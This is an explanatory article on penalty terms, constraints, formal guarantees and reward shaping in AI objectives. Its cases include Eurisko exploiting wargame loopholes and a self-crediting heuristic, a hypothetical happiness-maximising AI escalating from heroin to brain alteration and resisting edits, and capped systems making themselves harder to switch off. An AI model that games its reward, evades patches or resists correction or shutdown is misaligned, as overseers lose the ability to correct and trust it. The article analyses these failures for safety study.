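# Formal safety guarantees and ad hoc penalty terms in AI objectives

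## What objectives, penalty terms and safety guarantees are

The objective of an AI system is the function that its designers build or train it to maximize. If the system then does something harmful, designers often add a penalty term, a quantity subtracted from the objective each time the harm occurs. An objective may accumulate many of these terms over time. A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement under certain assumptions. Designers also test their systems, and good test results give a further reason to trust them. Penalties, tests and proofs support different claims about a system.

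### Reward, policy and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, the program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which can be a lookup table in the simplest case or a neural network in harder ones. Designers write the reward and use training to search for a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the highest average over all the randomness in the world and in the policy.

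Rewards usually count for less the later they come. The designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. The sum to maximise is then

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the faster agent scores higher. At γ = 0 nothing counts beyond the immediate reward. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes discounting less arbitrary than it looks. A rule of thumb in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the agent's horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps: 100 steps for a factor of 0.99, 20 steps for 0.95.

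Discounting reduces the weight of future harms as well as future benefits. Suppose a robot nudges a shelf, and a vase gradually shifts to the edge and falls 300 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 for the breakage counts for about 0.05 at the moment of the nudge. The designer may have chosen that discount factor only to make the robot act quickly.

Training may not reach the policy that maximises the objective. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy a little at a time in whatever direction seems to raise the expected sum. Murphy notes that, for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one might score higher. Showing that an objective favours some behaviour therefore does not show that the trained system will behave that way.

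### The patched objective

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't penalize doing so. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar cleaning robot that rushes through the job and breaks a white vase. The designers forbid it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases too, then red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

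In an invented example, a clean room earns 10 points and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The straight path takes 15 steps and breaks a vase at step 7, while the path around the vase takes 17 steps and breaks nothing. After the first accident, the designers subtract 1 point for each broken white vase.

| Situation | Straight path, vase breaks | Path around, vase survives |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.60 | 8.43 |
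| White vase, penalty of 1 for white vases | 7.67 | 8.43 |
| Blue vase, penalty of 1 for white vases | 8.60 | 8.43 |

Without the penalty, breaking the vase gains the agent 0.17 points because it arrives two steps sooner. With the penalty, breaking a white vase scores well below leaving it intact. The penalty is zero for a blue vase, so the agent still breaks it.

In general a patched objective has the form

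U = R − c₁P₁ − c₂P₂ − … − cₙPₙ

Here U is the quantity whose expected value the system now maximises. R is the discounted sum of the rewards for the task, in this case the points for the clean room. Each P measures one unwanted thing. P₁ counts broken white vases and P₂ counts broken blue ones, both with the same discounting as R. Each c is a penalty coefficient, a positive number that sets how many points each unit of P subtracts from U. The number of patches so far is n.

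The formula does not limit n. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small simulated environments for safety tests, a robot moving a box should avoid breaking vases, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a designer who worries about a vase in advance can always penalise breaking it, but it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. Armstrong suggested having the robot learn the general rule from the list of patches.

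Reward hacking is when a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Murphy illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a user asks an agent for as many paperclips as possible. The agent may turn the whole world into a paperclip factory, because the user forgot to specify constraints such as not killing people. The broken vase is a smaller problem with the same cause, since the designers did not specify something they cared about.

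### Penalties and constraints

An agent will accept a penalty if the penalized action still earns more than the alternatives. The robot in the table spares the white vase because going around it takes only two extra steps. If a sofa blocks the way and the path around takes 40 steps, that path is worth 6.69 points and breaking the vase is worth 7.67, so the robot breaks it. Raising the penalty coefficient from 1 to 5 lowers the value of breaking the vase to 3.94, so the robot takes the 40-step path. If the path takes 100 steps, however, it is worth only 3.66, and the robot breaks the vase even with the higher coefficient.

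A constraint does not allow such a trade, because a solution must meet it even if that lowers task performance. If the constraint is to break no vases, the agent chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that break none. If every way of cleaning the room would break a vase, the agent leaves the room dirty.

The usual formal version is slightly different from this, and weaker. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the designer adds a cost function and a threshold d to the decision problem, and requires the expected discounted sum of costs to stay at or below d. This limits only the average, so with a cost of 1 for each broken vase and d = 0.1, a robot that breaks one vase in every ten runs meets the constraint. Only a threshold of zero rules out breakages. No amount of task reward can make up for violating the constraint, but the designer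 may have set it loosely.

Researchers disagree about whether to use constraints or penalties. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues for constraints because the right size for a penalty is hard to find. A penalty that is too large can keep the agent from exploring enough to learn, and one that is too small can lead to hazardous behaviour. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) argues that constraints work well if the designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too rigid as a general rule against side effects. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, for example. A penalty of the right size lets it do so for the large reward of the omelette, but deters it from breaking a vase for the small gain of a short cut. Most people would not want even the rule against breaking the vase to be absolute. *Understanding and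 Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while trying to save someone's life.

In practice, constraints and penalties are more alike than their definitions suggest. Algorithms for constrained problems usually turn the constraint into something like a penalty, using the Lagrangian method, as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) explains. These algorithms may still violate their constraints unacceptably often, according to *ROSARL* (2023), because designers typically set a large cost threshold. *ROSARL* proposes a better penalty, whose size the agent estimates as it learns, and proves that the right penalty leads to behaviour with the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state, though that probability may not be zero. Whether a penalty can fully replace a constraint depends on its size, and *Safe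 Value Functions* (2021) examines which penalties ensure that solutions of the penalised problem also solve the constrained one.

A large penalty can come close to a safety guarantee without being one. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a model for emotional-support conversations that, in high-risk states, receives a positive reward for choosing a safe strategy and a reward of −P for choosing any other. As P grows without limit, the probability of a safe strategy tends to 1, given certain assumptions about how the policy turns values into choices. The researchers disclaim a strict guarantee because any real P is finite and the system sometimes acts at random in order to explore. After training, they found an advantage for safe strategies in 90.8% of the high-risk samples.

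### Specification, proof and trusted base

A specification is a mathematical statement of the behaviour or outcomes that count as acceptable. For example, "at every step, the robot is at least 5 centimetres from every vase" is a specification once the designers have defined how to measure the distance, but "do not damage things" is too vague.

A formal guarantee is a proof, from stated assumptions, that a system meets its specification in every case those assumptions allow. Others can check each step of the proof, and it can cover infinitely many runs, including runs that nobody will ever observe. A proper statement of the guarantee must include the assumptions.

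The proof for the cleaning robot can be short. It assumes that the robot moves at most 2 centimetres per step, that its distance sensor errs by at most 1 centimetre, that the vases stay where they are, and that the robot starts at least 5 centimetres from all of them. One rule overrides the rest of the robot's policy, which is that it stands still whenever the sensor reads less than 8 centimetres to any vase. Suppose a step begins with every vase at least 5 centimetres away. If the robot stands still, the distances do not change. If it moves, the sensor read at least 8 centimetres to every vase, so each was really at least 7 centimetres away and is still at least 5 centimetres away after the move. Since the robot starts at least 5 centimetres from every vase and no step brings it closer than that, it always stays at least 5 centimetres away.

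The guarantee holds regardless of the rest of the policy and the reward the designers used to train it. It also holds for a robot that moves to within 8 centimetres of a vase and stays there forever without cleaning the dirty room, because the specification did not mention cleaning.

The trusted base is everything the proof assumes. For the robot, this includes that the bounds on movement and sensor error hold, that the vases don't move, that the hardware works, and that the robot runs the same program as the one in the proof. If a computer checked the proof, the trusted base also includes the checking software. If a cat pushes a vase towards the robot, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the proof is correct.

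### Three claims about one robot

Suppose the designers reassure a buyer by saying, "We penalised every failure we saw." This claim is about the log of failures and the list of penalty terms. It is false if the log includes a broken blue vase but the objective has no term for blue vases. It is still true if the robot breaks a green vase next week, or breaks a white vase because the way around was too long.

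They might say, "We tested it and found nothing." That would be false if the test records contained a breakage. If the cameras missed a breakage, the statement would still be true, but it would be much weaker evidence. A breakage in the buyer's living room would not contradict it. To predict from the record what the robot will do at home, the buyer has to assume that the living room resembles the test rooms, that the robot has not changed since the tests, and that there were enough runs, which is partly a statistical question.

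Or they might say, "We proved that it never breaks a vase if these assumptions hold." This is false if the proof contains an invalid step, even if no vase ever breaks. It is also false if the theorem doesn't establish what the sentence claims. The theorem above is about distance and the sentence is about breaking, and if the robot trails a power cord, the cord can pull down a vase that the robot never approaches. The designers would have to add "no cord" to their assumptions or prove something about cords. The claim remains true despite the cat, because the cat makes an assumption false and the guarantee covers only cases where the assumptions hold.

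The same claims recur for systems much larger than this robot, and each raises a question. Forbidden strategies that return in a slightly different form help show how lists of patches grow, as do the reward functions of robots and self-driving cars, which designers build from many terms. Comparing penalised and constrained problems mathematically helps show when a penalty suffices, as do attempts to replace the list with one general penalty for side effects. The successive repairs to a shutdown button, and the corrections that developers apply to language models that hack their rewards, test whether a patch holds. The statistics of failure-free tests help show what one can infer from a clean record, as do the safety arguments that Google DeepMind and OpenAI build on their own testing. What a proof covers depends on its specification and its trusted base, which one can examine in the proofs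 about a collision-avoidance network and an agent framework, and in the proposal to prove whole AI systems safe.

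## Why blocked strategies return in a slightly different form

When designers forbid a harmful strategy, a system that searches for high-scoring strategies may find a similar one. Something like this happened at a war-game tournament in the early 1980s. After a computer program won with a fleet it had designed, the organisers changed the rules to stop that fleet, and the program won again the next year.

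### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko that ran experiments, looked for patterns in the results and turned them into new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat counted about 50 design choices per ship with roughly ten options for each, which gives some 10⁵⁰ possible ships, before combining them into fleets.

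Lenat gave the program a conventional fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the designs, simulated battles between the variants and drew design rules from the winners. Lenat reviewed the results roughly every twelve hours, deleting heuristics he thought mistaken and rewarding those he liked. He credited 60% of the eventual victory to himself and 40% to the program. The fleet that entered the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty faster ships with little armour and one enormous gun each. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5, which was a smaller share of Eurisko's fleet than of the enemy's. Three exchanges later, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

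Eurisko's fleet also relied on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit had no effect on how well the ship fought. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes other tricks. Players had to hold back part of their tonnage as fuel tenders, and Eurisko's side used warships for this, so a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one from the rear. Eurisko also designed fighters that travelled to the battle without a carrier and then dropped the extra equipment, and a tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, the rest of the fleet could retreat behind this ship, repair itself and start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations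 and surrendered.

For 1982 the organisers banned the self-transporting fighters, made trading places slower and prohibited repairs. (Lenat's two papers differ on whether the agile ship became illegal or the ban on repairs made it nearly useless.) According to Lenat, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because a crippled ship would have lowered the agility of the whole fleet. This had much the same effect as trading places, which had also taken damaged ships out of the front line.

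Eurisko's 1982 fleet won as well. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. The new rules had made many of the program's best designs illegal or useless, but Lenat notes that most of its general heuristics still worked, such as going nearly, but not quite, to an extreme. The rules had eliminated particular ships without affecting the search that produced them. The organisers planned further changes for 1983, and according to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction of the tournaments, they also asked Lenat not to take part.

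Lenat gives no count of the loopholes before and after, so his comparison is an impression, and he had a program to promote. *Note to Self* points out that the tournament seems to have raised its permitted technology level by one each year, which may also have created some of the new openings. But a draft in Lenat's files, Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), gives the general picture some independent support. Housman proposed dropping repairs and giving attackers at least a small chance of hitting any ship. He does not mention Eurisko, and he attributes several of the loopholes to players in general. He says many players tried to use robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots, for instance, and he suggested making the rule against robots more specific. A reviewer's note in the draft already points out that one of the proposed rules might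 let a player hide a huge warship between two small fighters.

A sceptical discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, suggests that the victory reveals more about the game than about Eurisko, since anyone who simulated enough battles might have found a similar fleet. The case would still be just as strong as evidence about patches, because it would mean that an unremarkable search was enough to get past them. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that enthusiasts have found Eurisko's code in a public archive and that one of them has run it, so outsiders can now study the search.

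### The happiness-maximising agent

The general argument comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The nearest unblocked strategy is the plan most similar to a forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover.

The article describes a hypothetical AI system whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As its designers make it more capable, it considers more options, including giving people heroin. The designers notice this plan before the system acts on it, and they add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin. The system plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it plans to invent a new one. They broaden the penalty to cover any psychoactive drug that the system forces on people, and it plans to build a separate machine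 to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. When the designers penalise persuasion too, the system goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But it keeps growing more capable, until the designers can no longer edit its objective against its will. It then plans to alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, which requires no drugs.

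Each round has the same form. The system maximises an objective Uᵢ, and the best plan it can find, Xᵢ, is harmful. The designers add a penalty Pᵢ, so the next objective is

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

and the best plan now seems acceptable. Then the system becomes able to consider more plans. Suppose that one of the new ones, X′, scores nearly as well under Uᵢ as Xᵢ did, and that the penalty does not cover it, so Pᵢ(X′) = 0. Then Uᵢ₊₁(X′) = Uᵢ(X′), and if this is still higher than the score of any harmless plan, the system chooses X′ or something that scores even better. The penalty lowered the score of heroin, but the objective still counts happy brain states, which is why heroin scored well to begin with.

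A problem is patch-resistant if we expect it to reappear in another form after simple corrections. The happiness objective is an example, and designing a shutdown button that a system has no incentive to resist may be another.

Most of the rounds in this story do no damage, because the designers see each plan in advance and can still change the objective. Arbital grants that the story might end well if the system kept submitting its new plans for review and never deceived its designers or resisted being edited, but advises against relying on that. Each successful patch shows only that the designers dealt with the plans the system could think of at the time, so the patches give no assurance that the last round will be safe.

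### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the conditions for the argument

The argument applies only to systems that search for plans and judge them by their consequences, or by some other criterion that similar plans are likely to satisfy. It does not apply to a thermostat, which will not look for another way to heat the room when one setting is forbidden.

The pattern also needs a rich domain, meaning one with too many possibilities for anyone to check them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is a close substitute, because the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each edge square on two. Heroin, by contrast, has many close substitutes among other drugs.

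Finally, the pattern requires that the designers cannot fully state what they want. Chess is too complex to check exhaustively, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a program that aims at checkmate needs no list of forbidden blunders. A blunder makes winning less likely, and a better search will avoid it without a patch. A weak program can still show the pattern. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some unknown reason. If the programmers forbid this, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The program's definition of winning is complete, but it estimates badly which moves lead to a win, and the patch doesn't correct the estimates.

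People's values are much harder to define than checkmate. "Poisonous" is a single word, but a chemist would find the set of all poisonous molecules extremely complicated to describe. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in bad ways" seems like a simple instruction because people already know which ways are bad. A system that already contained this knowledge would not need the patches. Supplying it would take a great deal of information, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to be enough.

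All of these conditions held for the organisers of the Eurisko tournament, who wanted reasonably realistic battles but failed to ensure them with a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had nothing to patch, since he wanted to win and the rules defined winning exactly. The tournament also suggests that "nearest" is too strong. The self-sinking ship was a close substitute for an old trick, but the fast, unarmoured fleet of 1982 was almost the opposite of the fleet it replaced. The argument works as long as some harmful plan outscores the harmless ones and escapes the patches, however different it is from the plans already patched.

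### Thirty plans, then three hundred

The number of patches needed depends on how broadly each one applies. Suppose a system can consider 30 harmful plans that score higher than the best harmless one, and each patch removes four of them. After eight patches, none are left and the system behaves well. Then the designers give it more computing power, and it can consider 300 such plans, including the original 30. If the patches cover only the plans they list, 270 remain, and removing them takes another 68 patches. If each patch captures a general concept, so that the penalty for heroin also covers cocaine, the newly invented drug and the altered brains, few or none may remain.

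| Share of the 270 new plans that the old patches cover | Harmful plans left | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 270 | 68 |
| 90% | 27 | 7 |
| 99% | about 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The dispute about patching is largely about which row of this table is realistic. Even 99% coverage is less safe than it looks, because the system picks the plan with the highest score rather than a random one. All three uncovered plans outscore every harmless plan, so the system will choose one of them until someone adds another patch. Coverage also has to improve as the search widens. If the next expansion takes the number of plans from 300 to 3,000 and the patches cover 90% of the new ones, 270 will be left uncovered, ten times as many as before.

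### Inferring the rule behind the patches

Armstrong wanted the cleaning robot to learn a general rule from its patches. He pointed out that even the ban on breaking white vases requires some learning, because the robot has to apply it in every room and every kind of light. The more ambitious hope is that a system could infer restrictions unlike any of its patches, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether this can work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

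Many rules fit the same patches. Patches written after five broken vases fit "do not break vases", but they also fit "do not break anything fragile" and "do not break anything while the designers are watching". More patches of this kind cannot rule out the last rule, because designers only write them for accidents they see.

Some people are optimistic that a learned patch might apply well beyond its examples, because neural networks generalise well. Image classifiers often do well on new images even though they have enough adjustable parameters to memorise the old ones, perhaps because training favours simple patterns. A rule about all vases is simpler than one that lists white, blue and mauve-turquoise vases. Others appeal to common sense. A boy scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break blue ones.

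But a preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is the simple one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes when someone presses the button" is much simpler than an account of what those people value, and it fits the data just as well. Unlike the robot, the boy also already knows a lot about shops and grandfathers, so he can work out why his grandfather is angry and needs only one example.

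An example from Lenat, unrelated to AI safety, shows why the reason for a rule can matter. A program for cleaning up chemical spills has rules that recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, lye can replace it for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because it also neutralises them. Lye does not work for sulphuric acid, because there the lime also has to form an insoluble compound that settles out, and the compound that lye forms is soluble. A program can tell these cases apart only if it stores the justification for each rule. Likewise, the reason for banning heroin also applies to cocaine, which the ban itself does not cover. Designers could attach reasons to their patches, which would probably help. But to give the reasons in full, they would have to state what people value, and they resorted to patches because they could not do that.

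Attempts to stop language models from hacking their rewards provide some of the evidence on how far learned corrections generalize.

### Making takeover unprofitable

Another defence of constraints is that they can make takeover harder even if they don't cover every harmful plan. Suppose one person proposes an objective for a very capable AI system, and another describes how the system could satisfy it by taking over the world. The first person adds a constraint, the second finds a loophole, and they repeat this many times. This shows that there are loopholes, but the later ones may be much harder to exploit than the early ones. If takeover requires capability X without the constraints and a higher capability Y with them, designers can keep adding constraints until Y is beyond what early systems can do. As in ordinary debugging, repeated patching might then make steady progress, lowering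 the chance of takeover from 99% to 90%, then to 80%, and eventually almost to zero.

Some constraints make many plans harder or less rewarding at once. If a system gets no credit beyond its millionth paperclip, it gains little by turning the planet into paperclips. If only the paperclips it makes this year count, it cannot spend twenty years accumulating power first. If it loses all credit for causing a single death, it would have to subjugate billions of people without one fatal accident. Each constraint has loopholes, but a plan that evades one is likely to violate another. Unlike the patches on the happiness objective, these constraints limit what the system can gain from any plan, including plans that nobody has imagined.

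This is a good argument that a patched objective need not be as dangerous as the original, but the percentages are only illustrative and the constraints have to work as intended. A system with a cap of a million paperclips can still raise its probability of reaching the cap, for example from 99% to 99.9%, by making itself harder to switch off. A time limit fails if the system can change the clock. The rule about deaths has to define what counts as causing a death. Tight limits also reduce what the system can do, since a planner that ignores everything after the next minute will be bad at long-term projects. The argument is also only about takeover, and its defenders accept that a system with all of these constraints could still harm a lot of people by accident.

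### Whitelists and other alternatives

Arbital recommends whitelisting over blacklisting. A whitelist allows only the actions it lists, whereas a blacklist allows everything it does not list. In the numerical example, a whitelist of five harmless plans excludes all 300 harmful ones, and it still excludes harmful plans when the search widens. It also excludes every good plan that the designers did not think of. The tournament organisers could have stopped Eurisko by allowing only ships from a fixed catalogue, but that would have eliminated the design contest. Whitelist entries can also be too broad. "Give people medicine" might allow the heroin again, so the article recommends conservative categories.

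Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of this in the comments on the article but doubted that it describes a system anyone will build. He thought that maximising some quantity and excluding bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and that designers who want something they cannot define will have to build a system that does not maximise an explicitly defined objective. He may be right about very capable systems, although designers of weaker ones routinely use penalty terms. He and the article's author then narrowed their disagreement to whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. The author expected that they would. Christiano had in mind systems that act as an overseer would approve, but the author suspected that these would also turn out to be maximisers once someone worked out the details.

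### Imagined attacks and short lists of assumptions

Lenat's program Eurisko rated each of its heuristics by usefulness, and one of the first that it created soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He could have deleted it, but other heuristics might have inflated their ratings in other ways. Since heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, they could also have tampered with any safeguard he added. He settled on a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

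In a 2017 dialogue about computer security, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, distinguished what he called ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and adds a defence against each one, while someone with a security mindset looks for an argument that the system is safe and tries to make it depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a company that keeps its users' passwords in a file can try to think of every way an intruder might read the file and block them all. If it instead stores only scrambled versions from which the passwords are very hard to recover, it no longer has to assume that nobody will read the file.

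Lenat's protected code is closer to the scrambled passwords than to a list of blocked attacks. It depends on heuristics being unable to modify it, and a programmer can check that without imagining every way a heuristic might change the code.

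## Robot and driving rewards built from many terms

Designers also add terms to an objective to help a system learn, and these can backfire too. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first the program steers mostly at random and almost never reaches a distant goal, so a reward for arriving teaches it very little. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the program learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

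Circling earned points because the reward counted movement towards the goal and ignored movement away from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre of approach earns one point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle of radius 20 metres around the start takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away, so it earns 40 points. After 25 laps the bicycle has as many points as the direct ride earns, and it can keep circling for more. If the reward also subtracted a point for each metre of retreat, a lap would earn nothing.

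### When an added reward is harmless

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is harmless. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), which is any function that gives each state a number, such as a higher number for states nearer the goal. Each step then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

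where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. They proved that this addition never changes which policies are best.

Adding up the extra rewards over a whole run shows why. With the discounting included, the sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. The starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

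For example, suppose three places, A, B and C, form a one-way ring. At C the agent can either return to A or leave for the goal, which gives 10 points and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going from A to the goal is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 points, and circling forever is worth 0. To speed up learning, the designers add 3 points for the step from A to B and 3 for the step from B to C. The trip to the goal is then worth 13.8 points. Each lap earns 5.7 points and endless laps are worth 21.0, so the best policy is to circle forever.

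Instead, the designers could set Φ to 0 at A, 10 at B, 20 at C and 0 at the goal. The step from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and the step from B to C earns an extra 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. The step from C to either A or the goal subtracts 20 points. Over one lap, the discounted extra rewards sum to 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 20 = 0.

| Reward | A to the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
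| Goal only | 8.1 | 0 |
| Goal plus 3 points for each step towards C | 13.8 | 21.0 |
| Goal plus potential-based reward | 8.1 | 0 |

Shaping that is not potential-based can be harmless. With a bonus of 1 instead of 3, reaching the goal would score higher than circling, 10.0 points to 7.0. But the designers could only be sure of this by working out the scores for this particular ring. Every shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment, as Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping*.

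The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) discusses agents that get stuck in front of a wall because their potential measures distance to the goal without accounting for obstacles. In grid-world tests in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a time limit caused some runs to get stuck. The agent's potentials were large negative numbers, and running out of time was treated as reaching a final state with a potential of zero, so the agent received a large reward. It then kept returning to the square where an earlier run had stopped.

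The theorem also doesn't prove safety, because it compares the objective with and without the extra term, and the original objective may already be bad. If the best way to earn the original reward is to knock over a vase, that is still the best way after the designers add a potential.

### Sums of five terms

*CycleRL* (2026) describes a bicycle robot whose controller learned from a longer reward, a weighted sum of five terms. One term gives a constant reward for every moment the bicycle stays up, a second rewards keeping to the commanded speed, and a third rewards keeping to the commanded heading. The constant reward is the same whether the bicycle rides straight or in circles, so the designers need the heading term to discourage circling.

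When designers add rewards together, an agent can collect one and neglect another. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, gives a small wheeled robot one reward for driving forward and another for pointing in the commanded direction. The sum also rewards driving fast in the wrong direction, so the tutorial multiplies the rewards instead. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a robot that faces directly away from the commanded direction and drives in reverse scores as well as one that faces it and drives forward.

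*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the full rewards from ten research papers on self-driving. The reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has five terms. Each measures a change since the previous step, and a metre of progress earns one point, which makes the terms easy to compare.

| What changes | Coefficient | Equivalent in progress along the route |
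|---|---|---|
| Distance covered, in metres | +1 | 1 metre per metre |
| Speed, in km/h | +0.05 | 5 centimetres per km/h |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | 0.02 millimetres for the maximum damage |
| Share of the car on the pavement | −2 | 2 metres for the whole car |
| Share of the car in the other lane | −2 | 2 metres for the whole car |

The damage penalty is negligible, so a crash matters only because it ends the run and the car can earn nothing more. The pavement penalty is flawed in a less obvious way. It depends on changes, so a car loses 2 points when it drives onto the pavement and regains them when it returns to the road, however far it drove among the pedestrians. Discounting makes the gain smaller than the loss, but the net loss is never more than 2 points. Terms that cancel out like this are good for guiding a learner without changing the best policy, but they make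 poor penalties because a penalty is supposed to change that policy.

Some lists are longer but mostly unused. In CommonRoad's *Training RL Agent with no obstacle*, a forum thread about software for driving research, a user posted settings with at least 15 coefficients, ten of them zero, for things like sideways jerk, driving in reverse and behaviour at stop signs. The user had already switched to a shorter list, with terms for collisions, tyre friction, leaving the road, running out of time and reaching the goal.

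### Nineteen driving papers

Driving researchers apparently did not change how they do shaping after the 1999 theorem, although Parr claims in his slides that "everybody changed how they do shaping". Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the middle of the lane, for instance, or to avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a car should sometimes change lanes to get away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers that the reviewers studied most closely, eight were among the 13, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

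The reviewers also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both scores for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher score. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route gets about 500 points for its progress, while the parked car gets none.

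A reward that favours the parked car may still tolerate far too many crashes. One of the ten papers studied cars crossing an intersection, with a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Suppose a successful crossing takes 10 seconds, a crash happens after 5, and a car that refuses to go waits out the 20-second limit. These outcomes score 0.5, −10.25 and −1. If p is the probability of crossing safely, going and waiting are equally good when

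0.5p − 10.25(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.86. The reward therefore favours going even if 13% of attempts end in a crash. Knox and colleagues made a similar calculation for all nine rewards and found that none required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for those teenagers.

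These comparisons cover only the rewards, and the trained cars may have driven better or worse than their rewards required. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where ordinary road safety doesn't matter. A practical argument for mild collision penalties is that a car that still crashes often may learn from heavy ones to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the car learns. Another option is to replace the penalty with a constraint.

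Most of these rewards seem to have come from trial and error. Eight of the research teams told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. This probably works well against conspicuous failures. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that the designers had caught them and retuned the reward. Subtler problems can remain, as in the racing game, where the car missed the best racing line because its reward encouraged it to keep to the middle of the track. Weights that suit the test conditions may also have unknown effects in other conditions, or after the longer training that designers typically give the final version.

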